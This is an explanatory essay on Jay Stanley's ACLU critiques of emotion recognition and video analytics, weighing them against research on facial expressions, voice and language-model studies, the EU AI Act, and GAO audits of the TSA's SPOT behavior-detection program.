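# Jay Stanley's skepticism of emotion recognition and AI behavior detection

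## What Jay Stanley argues

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where he writes about privacy and edits a blog on emerging technology. In June 2019 he published *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report on what happens when surveillance cameras come with software that interprets what they film. It surveys the products on sale and the research behind them, describes seven dangers and proposes rules. Only a few pages concern machines that supposedly read emotions, but he has written about mind-reading technology in shorter posts before and since. He argues that the technology does not work, and that using it on people against their will would be wrong even if it did.

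### What the software is supposed to do

Video analytics is software that interprets camera footage. Most of what vendors sold in 2019 was fairly mundane. A customer could draw a virtual tripwire across a doorway and get an alert when somebody crossed it, or get one when a person lingered too long, left a bag behind or lay motionless on the floor. Human guards can do all of this, but they are expensive and lose concentration after about 20 minutes of watching monitors. Stanley thinks the change matters so much because cheap software removes both limits.

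The makers of emotion recognition systems say they can infer what a person feels from the face, voice, body movement or physiological signs. A camera can't directly record what someone feels, believes or intends, so these systems need some way to link outward signs to inner states.

Systems that read emotion from faces usually start from six "basic" emotions: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* traces the idea to the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who half a century ago showed photographs of expressions to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and concluded that people everywhere read such faces in the same way. They also developed the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalog of facial movements that many software companies now use. To train a system, a company typically collects many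 pictures of faces, has people label them "happy" or "angry", and adjusts the software until it reproduces the labels. The software therefore learns to guess what an onlooker would say about a face, which may differ from what the person was feeling. Some companies also check what people feel. Zenus, a Texas firm, told the magazine that it had run live tests in which people reported their own feelings.

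Stanley describes several other signals that researchers and companies have tried. The table lists what each instrument records and, separately, what people want to conclude from it.

| Signal | What the instrument records | What people hope to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facial expression | Muscle movements, often coded with FACS | The six basic emotions and their intensity |
| Facial vibration (VibraImage) | Tiny vibrations of facial muscles | Agitation |
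| Remote physiology | Heart rate and breathing, by ordinary camera | Stress |
| Body movement | Posture and small motions | Happiness or sadness, intentions |
| Gaze | Direction and appearance of the eyes | Intent, interest, drug use, mental illness |
| Gait | How a person walks | Identity, injury, illness, sometimes emotion |

Some of these were already in use outside the laboratory. Russian officials used VibraImage at the Sochi Olympics to look for agitated people in crowds. Affectiva, a company that sells driver monitoring, said its product could sense anger, frustration and confusion as well as fatigue. Remote heart-rate measurement was less developed because it required the subject to stay still for 20 seconds. In the 2019 report, Stanley treats gait mainly as a way to identify people or reveal a medical condition. He counts it as a way of reading emotion only in a post for the ACLU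 the following month.

### The argument in four premises

Stanley does not number his premises, but the reasoning goes like this:

1. Cameras and software can record outward appearance and movement, perhaps with great precision.
2. Outward movement and physiology do not reliably reveal an inner state.
3. People in authority will believe the software's output anyway.
4. They will therefore act against people who have done nothing wrong: stop them, blacklist them or, at worst, shoot them.

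Stanley first concedes that software can detect facial movements. In his July 2019 post for the ACLU, he quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who told him that the best algorithms do this very well when the face is frontal, well lit and unobstructed. But in her view, they cannot infer what the movements mean. If she is right, better computer vision does not help, because a person whose scowl is measured more accurately may still be angry, confused or suffering from gas (her examples).

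The second premise needs the most empirical support. Stanley supports it with a large review of research on facial expression and with the history of the polygraph. He then extends the finding about faces to body language and gait because, he writes, "it stands to reason". This is plausible, but a review of facial movements cannot establish it, and body language and gait each need their own evidence.

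The third premise is a prediction about how people will act. If guards ignored the software's readings, a false one would do little damage. On the fourth premise, the worst outcomes in the report are hypothetical. Stanley imagines a police officer firing at someone after a camera wrongly identifies the person as hostile and full of anger, but he cites no case in which this happened. In his other example, jurors, not software, misread a foreign defendant's face and choose death over prison. This shows that a mistaken belief about faces can have grave consequences, but not how often software would cause them.

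### The polygraph comparison

A polygraph records bodily signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. In theory, lying produces a bodily response, so a jump in the trace after a question suggests a lie, but someone has to decide which jumps count. In *How Lie Detectors Enable Racial Bias*, Stanley (2018) discussed records that *Wired* had obtained from police departments and lawsuits over the screening of job applicants. Failure rates varied widely between examiners, and examiners failed Black people disproportionately often. Stanley argues that because the trace is inconclusive, examiners rely on their personal impressions of applicants, and the result is then mistaken for a scientific measurement. He makes the same complaint about SPOT, a program that trained US airport officers to identify possible terrorists by their behavior.

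Stanley argues that emotion recognition repeats the polygraph's basic mistake of assuming that bodily signs correlate reliably with mental states. The comparison strongly supports his third premise, because it shows that public agencies can rely on an instrument for decades after scientists have turned against it. US law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors since 1988, and courts generally refuse the results as evidence, but the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and many police departments kept using lie detectors to screen applicants.

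The polygraph record supports the second premise less well than Stanley suggests. In the 2019 report he writes of a century of failure and concludes that there is "simply no way" to make the correlation reliably. His 2018 post approvingly repeats *Wired*'s gloss on an expert report from the National Academies, that polygraphs are "pseudoscientific hokum". But MIT Technology Review quotes the Academies' 2003 report as finding that polygraphs detect liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". A polygraph therefore provides some information, though it may still be far too blunt to justify denying someone a job, and the report's lead author called it too blunt for national security. For the second premise to be consistent with the 2003 finding, "reliably" has to mean something like "reliably enough to act on against an individual". If Stanley means that the body gives no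 usable information about the mind at all, the polygraph record contradicts him.

The two technologies also differ in ways that weaken the case for emotion recognition. A polygraph examiner at least knows which question came just before the pulse jumped, but when a camera in a shopping mall records a scowl, there is no question to link it to. The person on camera may not know they are being measured. There is no examiner in the room, but personal judgment still enters through the people who labeled the training pictures and the guard who receives the alert.

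### Two fears, and a man in a shopping mall

In the fourth section of the 2019 report, Stanley gives a "relatively face-value" account of what companies and researchers claim, though he warns that the field is full of hype. He writes that computer perception of mood will make subtler surveillance possible. The fifth section covers the dangers. One is that cameras will collect new kinds of data, such as whether a person is prone to anger, depressed, docile or a potential troublemaker. Another is that many of the tools are bogus or untested, and he is especially skeptical of emotion detection. He concludes that the public should be scared both that the technology won't work and that it will.

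Stanley can consistently fear that some video analytics will work and doubt that others will, because a virtual tripwire may work while a mood reader fails. The two positions are harder to reconcile for emotion recognition alone. If reading minds by video is impossible, as Stanley says, nobody needs to fear its success. But he also describes a harm that does not depend on accuracy, which is that people will censor themselves if they believe a machine is judging them. In his example, two old friends are being silly in the street until one of them remembers that the cameras overhead are evaluating every move. Probably no alarm goes off, but they stop having fun.

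His longest illustration is fictional. Robert stops at a mall on his way home from work after a coworker has been rude to him. The camera system classifies him as angry from his face, and his eye movements, heart rate and body movement are consistent with anger. The system also registers that he is young and male, and that his clothes are of a kind it has learned to associate with antisocial behavior. Cameras swivel to follow him. The software reads the text on his T-shirt and a tattoo on his arm, counts both as further signs of risk, and sends an alert to security staff. When he pulls out his gloves, a receipt falls from his pocket, and the system sounds an alarm for an abandoned object.

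Guards accuse him of littering. He is visibly annoyed, and they turn belligerent, partly because of the rating the software gave him. They ban him from the mall and enter his photograph, body dimensions and gait into the system so that it will sound an alarm if he returns or visits the owner's other properties. He appeals, but the mall won't share the footage. Some of his friends start dressing more conservatively.

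The emotion reading in this story is apparently correct, since Robert has had a bad day and looks it. The system goes wrong at the next step, when it treats his anger as evidence of a threat. Stanley's second premise combines these two steps, but they can fail separately. Software may misjudge what a person feels, or it may judge correctly and still fail to predict what the person will do. The scenario also shows how weak signals gain force when combined. None of the items would justify sending a guard, but the software adds them up into a score, and the guards see the score before they see Robert. His irritation at being hassled then seems to confirm it. Because the scenario is fictional, it can show how such a chain of events would work but not how often one occurs.

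### The objection that would survive accurate machines

The ACLU has opposed lie detectors since the 1950s, and never only over their accuracy. Stanley (2012) wrote *High-Tech “Mind Readers” Are Latest Effort to Detect Lies* after a defendant in a Maryland murder case tried to introduce a brain scan as evidence that he was telling the truth. The scan used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. Promoters of the method hoped to detect the decision to lie, whereas a polygraph detects at most the body's reaction to lying. They also hoped to get information from people who gave no answers, for instance by showing a suspect a picture of a murder weapon and checking the scan for signs of recognition.

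The judge excluded the scan, and Stanley thought that fMRI might well prove as unreliable as the polygraph. But he added that the ACLU had said since the 1970s that it would oppose even an accurate lie detector. He based the objection on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures, the Fifth, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, and human dignity. He also argued from history. For centuries English law barred the government from taking private papers for use as evidence, even with a warrant, because using a man's papers against him seemed close to making him testify against himself. The US Supreme Court still upheld that view in 1886. Stanley reasons that if a diary once deserved such protection, the inside of a person's head deserves at least as much. He repeated the objection in 2018, again about machines that might someday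 work.

No test result could refute this argument, so it has to be judged on legal and moral grounds. Stanley concedes that the law has moved far from the old rule on private papers. The argument also applies only to mind reading without consent, so it doesn't cover a defendant like the one in Maryland, who wanted the scan.

The argument about brain scanners is harder to apply to cameras, because people show their faces to everyone they pass. The 2019 report accepts that the First Amendment generally protects recording things in plain view in public, and a critic could say that using software to analyze a visible scowl is not a search. Stanley's argument is stronger for remote measurement of heart rate, which passersby cannot see. He argues that a government program collecting this data from people under no suspicion would violate the Fourth Amendment, though he presents this as the ACLU's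 belief, not a court ruling.

### From "we can't predict" to "never"

In 2012 Stanley declined to predict the future of brain reading. He wrote that it might lead to "incredible new places" or stall for decades, as artificial intelligence had. The AI comparison aged badly, because people often date the deep learning revolution to that same year, as Stanley notes in his 2019 report. In that report he drops his earlier caution on at least one point, writing that mind-reading by video camera is "never going to be possible".

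The two statements don't flatly contradict each other. A person could consistently give up on the camera while keeping an open mind about the scanner, because a scanner measures activity in the brain and a camera only records the outside of the body. But the evidence Stanley cites in 2019 is not strong enough to support "never". The polygraph's record and the review of facial expression research count heavily against existing methods and the assumptions behind them, but cannot rule out every future combination of signals and context.

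His 2012 post gives a reason that might be better. He wrote that the human mind is a swamp of shifting ambiguity and that some liars come to half-believe what they are saying. If there is sometimes no definite fact about whether a person is lying, no instrument can find one. But this argument would apply to brain scanners as much as to cameras, and he left the future of scanners open.

He has since sounded more careful. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) discusses vision language models, which combine image recognition with the broad knowledge language models learn from text. He notes that they will comment on the emotional state of people in a photograph, and even on their social class. He calls the models powerful but unreliable, writes that nobody knows how capable they will become, and does not repeat his earlier "never".

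### What he wants done

The 2019 report ends with 15 recommendations for government, and Stanley wants private companies to follow the same rules wherever their systems could affect the public. Four of the 15 bear directly on emotion and suspicion:

- **Number 8:** governments should never use video analytics to generate suspicion about the general public, or to collect identifiable data en masse.
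- **Number 13:** the systems should make no autonomous decisions that have legal implications or could seriously affect someone's life, unless that person has freely consented.
- **Number 14:** systems that make decisions about individuals, including flagging them as suspicious, should be transparent and fair. Where designers cannot prevent arbitrary or discriminatory results, governments should ban the use.
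- **Number 15:** the systems should not flag people who could not reasonably know that they were breaking a clear rule, and should never treat lawful behavior as grounds for suspicion.

Robert's case shows why the last of these matters most here. Number 13 would hardly have helped him, since human guards decided to ban him. Number 15 covers the alert itself. Neither being angry nor wearing a particular T-shirt breaks a rule, so the system could not have flagged him for either.

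The list contains no separate ban on emotion recognition, which is a little surprising because Stanley thinks emotion recognition is impossible. In the closest recommendation, number 2, he argues that legislatures should not approve significant uses of video analytics until the government has established that the technology is effective. Emotion recognition could never meet that standard by his account. But the recommendation does not define effectiveness, and a vendor whose software matches human labels on more than 90 percent of test photographs might well argue that it is effective.

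## What research on faces says about reading emotion

Software that matches human labels on 90 percent of its test photographs can reproduce what onlookers see in a face. It can reveal what the photographed person felt only to the extent that facial expressions match feelings, which psychologists have debated for at least a century. A few years before Stanley's report was published, the Association for Psychological Science asked five scientists from different sides of the debate to review the evidence together. The review took two years, though they had expected to finish in a few months.

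*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) concluded that a smile, a scowl or a frown is not enough to tell with confidence what someone feels. Stanley wrote about the review in his July 2019 ACLU post, *Experts Say 'Emotion Recognition' Lacks Scientific Foundation*. Barrett, a psychologist and one of the five researchers who conducted it, told him that they had started with very different expectations and weren't convinced they could agree, but they agreed unanimously after going through more than 1,000 papers.

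The panel's unanimity deserves some weight because two of its five members, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had run experiments that the review criticizes as flawed. In those experiments, they had labeled posed scowls and gasps as expressions of anger and fear. But Paul Ekman and Dacher Keltner, probably the best-known researchers on the other side, were not on the panel.

### Does a scowl mean anger?

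Someone who sees a scowl and infers anger is reasoning backwards, from an effect to one of its possible causes. What they need is p(anger | scowl), the probability that a person is angry given that the person is scowling. By Bayes' rule,

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl)

The chance that a scowling person is angry depends on how often angry people scowl, how often other people scowl, and the base rate, which is the share of people screened who are angry.

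In a hypothetical store, 50 of 1,000 shoppers are angry. If 30 percent of the angry shoppers scowl, and 5 percent of the rest scowl for other reasons, a camera that treats scowls as anger will flag 15 angry shoppers and about 48 others. Roughly three out of four alerts are then false positives. The 30 percent figure is close to what research supports, but the number of angry shoppers and the 5 percent figure are invented.

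The panel's first test was reliability, or how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, such as scowling when angry. Researchers typically show people something upsetting or funny, ask how they feel, and code how their faces move. Barrett and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face 22 percent of the time on average, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. In The Verge's *AI 'Emotion Recognition' Can't Be Trusted*, Barrett said people scowl in anger less than 30 percent of the time. The panel graded these results on a scale adapted from earlier work Keltner co-wrote, in which 70 to 90 percent is strong evidence and 20 to 39 percent is weak.

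The results were similar outside the laboratory. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other gave the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the corners of the eyes. Contact with an audience predicted this smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such weak links. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran new meta-analyses. When they counted only studies that had coded the full expected expression, they found an average effect of just .13. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply in the same journal, draws the opposite conclusion from their data, that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.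 Both can be right, because most effects in social psychology are far too small to settle anything about one particular person. An association can be larger than average and still be too weak for a security camera to judge someone's emotions.

The second test is specificity, which a scowl passes if people rarely scowl when they are not angry. The panel could give no overall estimate, because most studies never report how often the face appears without the emotion. But individual failures are easy to find. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* reports an experiment in which people talked over video in conditions meant to make the speaker angry, joyful or sad. The speakers reported the intended feelings, but their measured facial anger did not differ significantly between conditions. Their faces also showed about as much joy in the anger condition as in the joy condition.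 Software could not have used facial anger to identify the angry speakers, and it would have detected joy in people who said they were angry.

Stanley reports the specificity result as a finding that the same expressions do not reliably indicate the same emotions. More exactly, evidence of specificity is missing almost everywhere. This is a good reason not to buy an emotion recognition product, since a buyer can't estimate its false positives, but it doesn't prove that there is no link between particular expressions and particular emotions.

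The third test, generalizability, is whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. The panel found no studies of how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional episodes. Researchers had mostly asked people there to interpret photographs. Ekman had concluded from his photographs of the Fore that they made the predicted faces. But when other researchers showed the same pictures to Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, the islanders did not choose the predicted emotions more often than chance. They read the wide-eyed gasp that supposedly expresses fear as a threat.

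The method matters a great deal. People agree much more when they pick an emotion from a short list than when they use their own words, and list-based tests can produce agreement even about invented emotions with made-up expressions. The panel's grades for adults show the pattern:

| What researchers observed | Reliability | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spontaneous faces, developed countries | Weak | Unknown |
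| Spontaneous faces, remote societies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deliberately posed faces | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Choosing a word from a list, developed countries | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Labeling in own words, developed countries | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Labeling in own words, remote societies, since 2008 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The best scores come from tests of what people believe about faces, and the worst mostly from tests closer to daily life. Even professional actors don't consistently use the stereotypical expressions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories, and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity.

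Stanley mentions these three tests in his post but leaves out a fourth, validity. Even a perfectly regular link between a scowl and the label "anger" would prove little unless researchers could show independently that the person was angry. No objective measure can do this yet, so researchers mostly rely on what people report feeling. These reports are imperfect, since some people can't put their feelings into words.

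### What the panel did not conclude

Barrett and colleagues report that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, and that faces carry plenty of social information. Stanley quotes their passage on this, but his summary, that there is "no scientific support" for reading emotions from faces, is stronger than their finding of weak support in some kinds of study and missing evidence in others.

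The panel sees context as the main thing face-reading software lacks. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett gives the example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams. Viewers tend to misread her face until they see the whole photograph and learn that she had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Barrett and colleagues suggest in their review that scientists might one day classify emotions well by combining many signals that are weak on their own, including facial movements, posture, gait, tone of voice, heart activity, gaze and brain activity, with a record of the situation. They expect only a very rich set of measures to work, particularly if researchers study each person separately. This is a research proposal that has no results yet, but it is the part of the review that fits least well with Stanley's "never".

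It doesn't help vendors of surveillance cameras much, however. The proposed method would have researchers follow volunteers through many situations, fit them with sensors and ask them to annotate videos of themselves. A mall has no such data on a stranger who walks past its camera. Stanley's argument would have been stronger if he had claimed only that a camera can't read strangers' emotions.

### The case for shared expressions

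Ekman traced his basic emotions and their expressions to evolution. *From seeing to showing*, a recent review, suggests that the early dominance of his theory may have led researchers to focus on how people perceive expressions rather than how they produce them. That would help explain the gaps in the panel's table.

Modern defenders of the theory treat the scowl as a prototype of anger, a typical form around which real expressions vary, and explain many exceptions by social rules about which feelings to show. Barrett and colleagues reply that the variation is too large for this account. Even if the theory is true, software analyzing a neutral face cannot determine whether the person is calm or politely hiding anger.

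Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner propose a different alternative in an article accompanying the review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body, in ways that vary with culture and situation. They hope to map these patterns by using machine learning on large datasets. They largely agree with Barrett on Stanley's immediate target, because they too think that a model limited to six emotions and the face is inadequate. They disagree with her about how much order researchers would find with a richer model.

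Cowen, Keltner and colleagues looked for that order in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021). They used neural networks, trained on human judgments, to detect 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and checked which expressions went with which contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions. About 70 percent of the pattern of associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is serious evidence that expressions follow some common pattern, and it is stronger on generalizability than anything in the panel's table. But the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt, so the study cannot show how often a person with a given expression has the matching feeling, and the 70 percent is not an accuracy rate for reading emotions.

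Ekman has objected to how companies use his work. Dincer and Crawford (2022), in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*, a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, quote him as saying that the companies are "making claims for things there is no evidence for". Some of the companies had also become cautious. Amazon sold software that labeled faces as happy, angry or fearful for less than a tenth of a cent per image, but warned customers in its documentation not to treat the label as the person's internal emotional state. Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition service from general sale in June 2022, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, but kept the feature in an app for people with impaired vision.

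### From faces to bodies and voices

Stanley extends the finding beyond faces, but his post cites no study of body language or gait to support this. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, pride and shame have bodily expressions but no facial ones. A study of faces alone would miss them, and that failure would not be evidence about posture.

Stanley's guess holds up well for heartbeat, breathing and sweat. Barrett and colleagues report that summaries of hundreds of experiments found no reliable set of bodily changes for any emotion category. When people are angry, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Remote heart-rate measurement therefore has the same problem as inferring anger from a scowl, however accurately the camera measures heartbeats. Whether gait reveals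 emotion is a much more open question. The panel lists it as one signal among many that might help, which doesn't show whether gait works alone.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) ran a more direct test on voices in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on part of a large collection of podcast speech that outside listeners had rated for activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). They then compared the models' predictions with other speakers' ratings of their own feelings. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no agreement, and it can be negative. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other.

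On a set of unscripted monologues, the voice model's estimates of activation, or how excited a speaker is, agreed with outside raters' judgments at .48 but with the speakers' own ratings at only .03. Even a model that copied the raters perfectly would not have measured how excited the speakers felt, because the raters' agreement with the speakers was about −.04. For valence, or how positive or negative a speaker feels, agreement with the speakers' own ratings was .26 for the model and about .30 for the raters.

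Scores were higher on a second set of recordings, at .53 for activation and .42 for valence. But in those recordings, actors performed the conversations and rated their feelings only after watching themselves on video, which made them partly onlookers too. The monologues, whose speakers rated their feelings right after speaking, are closer to what Stanley is talking about. They support him on activation, which is the closest thing in the study to an "agitated" person in a crowd.

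### What newer AI models have shown

General-purpose AI models now take in video, sound and text together, which is a step toward the combination of signals that the panel recommended. *EmoS* (2026) presents test material for these models and reports a pilot task in which two of them, Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash, sorted clips into anger, joy, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise or neutral. Both scored below 70 percent, and the researchers decided to have people do the labeling. Newer models may well score higher. But human annotators choose the correct answers in this kind of test, so even a perfect score would show only that the software agrees with onlookers.

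Sometimes the people on screen don't feel the emotion they show. One widely used dataset consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. For *MELT* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o relabel it, and speech models trained on the new labels worked better on other datasets. That is useful for building software that responds sensibly to how people come across, but it is little evidence of what people feel, since an actor who plays heartbreak convincingly may not feel it. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and lists the scarcity of emotionally annotated data among the field's main problems. More labels from onlookers would not show whether people feel what they appear to feel.

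Stanley concedes that computers can detect facial movements, but even this was harder in everyday footage than under ideal conditions. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2017 contest in which 38 algorithms coded facial movements in unconstrained images. Accuracy was below 83 percent, compared with more than 90 percent for well-lit frontal faces. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but that helps only with measuring facial movements, not interpreting them.

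The result that most challenges Stanley's skepticism comes from the same work on self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, read transcripts and score how personally significant each passage was to the speaker. For the most significant monologues, its predictions of valence (how positive or negative the speaker felt) had very good agreement with the speakers' own ratings, at .8. For the least significant ones, agreement was near zero. So a machine can sometimes estimate valence, and it can partly identify in advance the cases where its estimates will be useful.

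But the language model analyzed words. A person who describes a painful divorce has already revealed much about how they feel, and within each significance group the language models did better than the model that analyzed the voice. Stanley's claim concerns faces, bodies and physiological signs, so this result has little bearing on it. It matters more for systems that also record conversations, where his argument would have to rely more on his moral objection.

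Evidence against Stanley's skepticism would have to show software matching what people privately report feeling, without access to their words, for strangers in ordinary places and across cultures. The software's makers would also have to publish how often it labeled people angry when they weren't. None of these studies comes close to meeting this standard.

### Europe's partial ban

The European Union's AI Act (2024) adopts much of this criticism. Its recitals, which explain the legal articles that follow, express serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion inference. They list three key shortcomings that match the panel's three tests almost word for word: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability.

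Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inference from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to a program that judges mood from written text alone. The ban would protect a mall's employees but not Robert, the shopper in Stanley's story.

Police and border agencies can still use emotion recognition on the public. The Act classifies emotion recognition systems and AI polygraphs as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight that take effect later than the ban. Users of emotion recognition must generally inform the people exposed to it, except where the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

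## What audits found about behavior detection at airports

For about a decade, the United States used specially trained officers rather than software to try to read travelers' emotions at its airports. Starting in 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed these officers at checkpoints to pick out possible attackers by how they looked and acted. Its Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) program was a large practical trial of the idea, which Stanley rejects, that outward signs reliably reveal what someone feels or intends.

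### How SPOT worked

The procedure is set out in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress. A passenger could go through up to three stages:

1. Two officers watched the line and exchanged a few words with passengers. The TSA trained them to recognize 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, or related indicators. They added up points for the signs they saw, judged against what was normal at that checkpoint. The TSA reckoned that an officer needed less than 30 seconds per passenger.
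2. If the points passed a threshold, the officers took the passenger and any companions aside. They patted them down, searched their bags, checked their documents and made "casual conversation" while looking for more signs. This took 13 minutes on average.
3. If the points passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police, who could question, release, detain or arrest the passenger.

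The TSA kept its list of suspicious signs secret until The Intercept published a leaked copy in March 2015. According to the ACLU's *Bad Trip* (2017), the list included yawning, whistling, arriving late for a flight and rubbing one's hands together. It also included opposite behaviors, such as avoiding eye contact and staring with wide-open eyes, or giving vague answers and giving overly specific ones.

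The TSA began testing SPOT in October 2003 and introduced it at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. The early trials tested whether airports could run the program, not whether it caught anyone. By fiscal 2012, about 3,000 SPOT officers were working at 176 airports, and the TSA had spent roughly $900 million on the program. The ACLU puts the total through 2015 at no less than $1.5 billion.

At the 49 airports the GAO analyzed, officers took about 61,000 passengers aside in fiscal 2011 and 2012. They referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, less than 1 percent of the passengers taken aside. Skift, citing the GAO, reported 1,083 arrests in the program's first four and a half years, none on terrorism charges.

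These numbers don't prove that SPOT failed, because attackers are so rare that even a perfect program might go years without an attacker to catch. But the TSA had little evidence to offer besides arrests over old warrants or drugs, which don't show that the program worked. Air marshals referred 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for terrorist ties, and the TSA rarely, if ever, learned the results.

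### Can officers see deception?

SPOT was based on the assumptions that people planning an attack would be afraid, stressed or deceptive, that it would show, and that an officer could spot it in a busy line. Most of the research covers only lying. The GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which together pooled the results of more than 400 studies from the past 60 years. People who judged from behavior whether someone was lying were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. One of the meta-analyses found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Another found that liars move their hands, feet and legs less than truthful people, which is the opposite of what most people expect.

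The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, replied that the conditions in this research didn't resemble those at an airport. The GAO answered that some of the studies covered high-stakes situations, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. The department also argued that SPOT only looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, and didn't try to identify liars or terrorists. But according to the program's own strategic plan, its purpose was to find people who intended harm. If SPOT detected only fear, it would be even harder to defend, because plenty of harmless people are afraid at airports, and somebody would still have to show that fear predicts an attack. The GAO found little research on reading intentions from behavior.

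The department's argument about conversation was stronger. It said officers also checked whether passengers' stories matched their behavior, tickets and belongings, and the GAO acknowledged promising research on interview techniques such as asking unexpected questions. But in SPOT, officers held the longer conversation after selecting someone, so the conversation can't justify the selection.

*Bad Trip* adds material from the TSA's own files. The ACLU requested the records in October 2014, sued for them with the New York Civil Liberties Union in March 2015, and received more than 13,000 pages. The report names no author. Hugh Handeyside of the ACLU's National Security Project, not Stanley, announced it in the post *New Documents Show This TSA Program Blamed for Profiling Is Unscientific* (Handeyside, 2017).

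The files contained many studies that contradicted the program. In one, people blinked less when they lied, while the TSA's list counted fast blinking as a sign of deception. Another found that police officers who relied on gaze aversion and fidgeting were the worst at detecting lies. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo concluded that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. An honest traveler whom an officer pulls out of line may therefore look deceptive.

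The ACLU was campaigning against SPOT, so it had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging passages. Still, the passages come from ordinary published research and fit the GAO's reading. The two reports probably draw on some of the same meta-analyses, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### The study in SPOT's favor

The TSA's strongest evidence was a study the department published in April 2011. For 11 months, officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers they had selected using SPOT and 71,589 they were supposed to select at random. The researchers counted passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if the police arrested them. Depending on the measure, SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely than random selection to identify such a passenger.

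The GAO found serious problems with this comparison. The officers knew which passengers were random picks and may have searched them less carefully. Some officers also made up their own ways of choosing at random, such as calling out a number like "seven" and stopping the seventh person. In addition, 61 percent of the random group came from July through September, compared with only 33 percent of the SPOT group, and air traffic volume and the mix of travelers change with the seasons.

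The most damaging flaw was that passengers selected by SPOT started the search with more points than passengers selected at random. SPOT passengers already had enough to cross the first threshold, while random passengers had few or none, yet officers called the police at the same total for both. Two people could therefore behave identically during the search, and only the SPOT passenger would be referred to the police, who might then discover an old warrant. Most of the SPOT arrests were for things like warrants, public intoxication or disorderly conduct, while every arrested passenger in the random group had forged documents or illegal items.

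The points problem mainly undermines the arrest figures. It doesn't account for any advantage SPOT had in finding forged documents, though less careful searches of the random group might. Even a real advantage there would show only that SPOT could catch people with something to hide, not that it could catch attackers. The GAO concluded that the study could not demonstrate the program's effectiveness.

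A separate part of the study used 247,630 past SPOT referrals to examine which signs were associated with high-risk outcomes, and reported that 14 of 41 were. When the GAO reran the analysis on the full data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk. Those 20 signs might not indicate low risk among passengers in general, because everyone in the data had already seemed suspicious enough for officers to take them aside. The GAO considered the data unreliable and concluded that they could not show whether the signs worked.

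The department defended the study partly by noting that a panel of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals had reviewed its methods. The panel met for one day, and the TSA did not let its members see the individual signs, the data or the full final report.

### The evidence in 2017, and what is left of the program

In 2013 the GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence that the signs worked. The department refused, arguing among other things that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. But the TSA later reduced the program's funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, for which it cited 178 sources.

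GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed all 178 sources that the TSA had cited to support its 36 behavioral indicators. Of these, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, screenshots of medical websites and similar material, and only 20 reported original research. Five of those 20 fell short of accepted research standards, and another 12 didn't apply to the indicators the TSA had cited them for. The remaining three supported eight indicators, which left 28 without valid evidence.

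The TSA had been using behavior detection at airports for ten years, yet this was the evidence it chose to present. Eight indicators did have some support, and the lack of a study doesn't prove that an indicator is useless.

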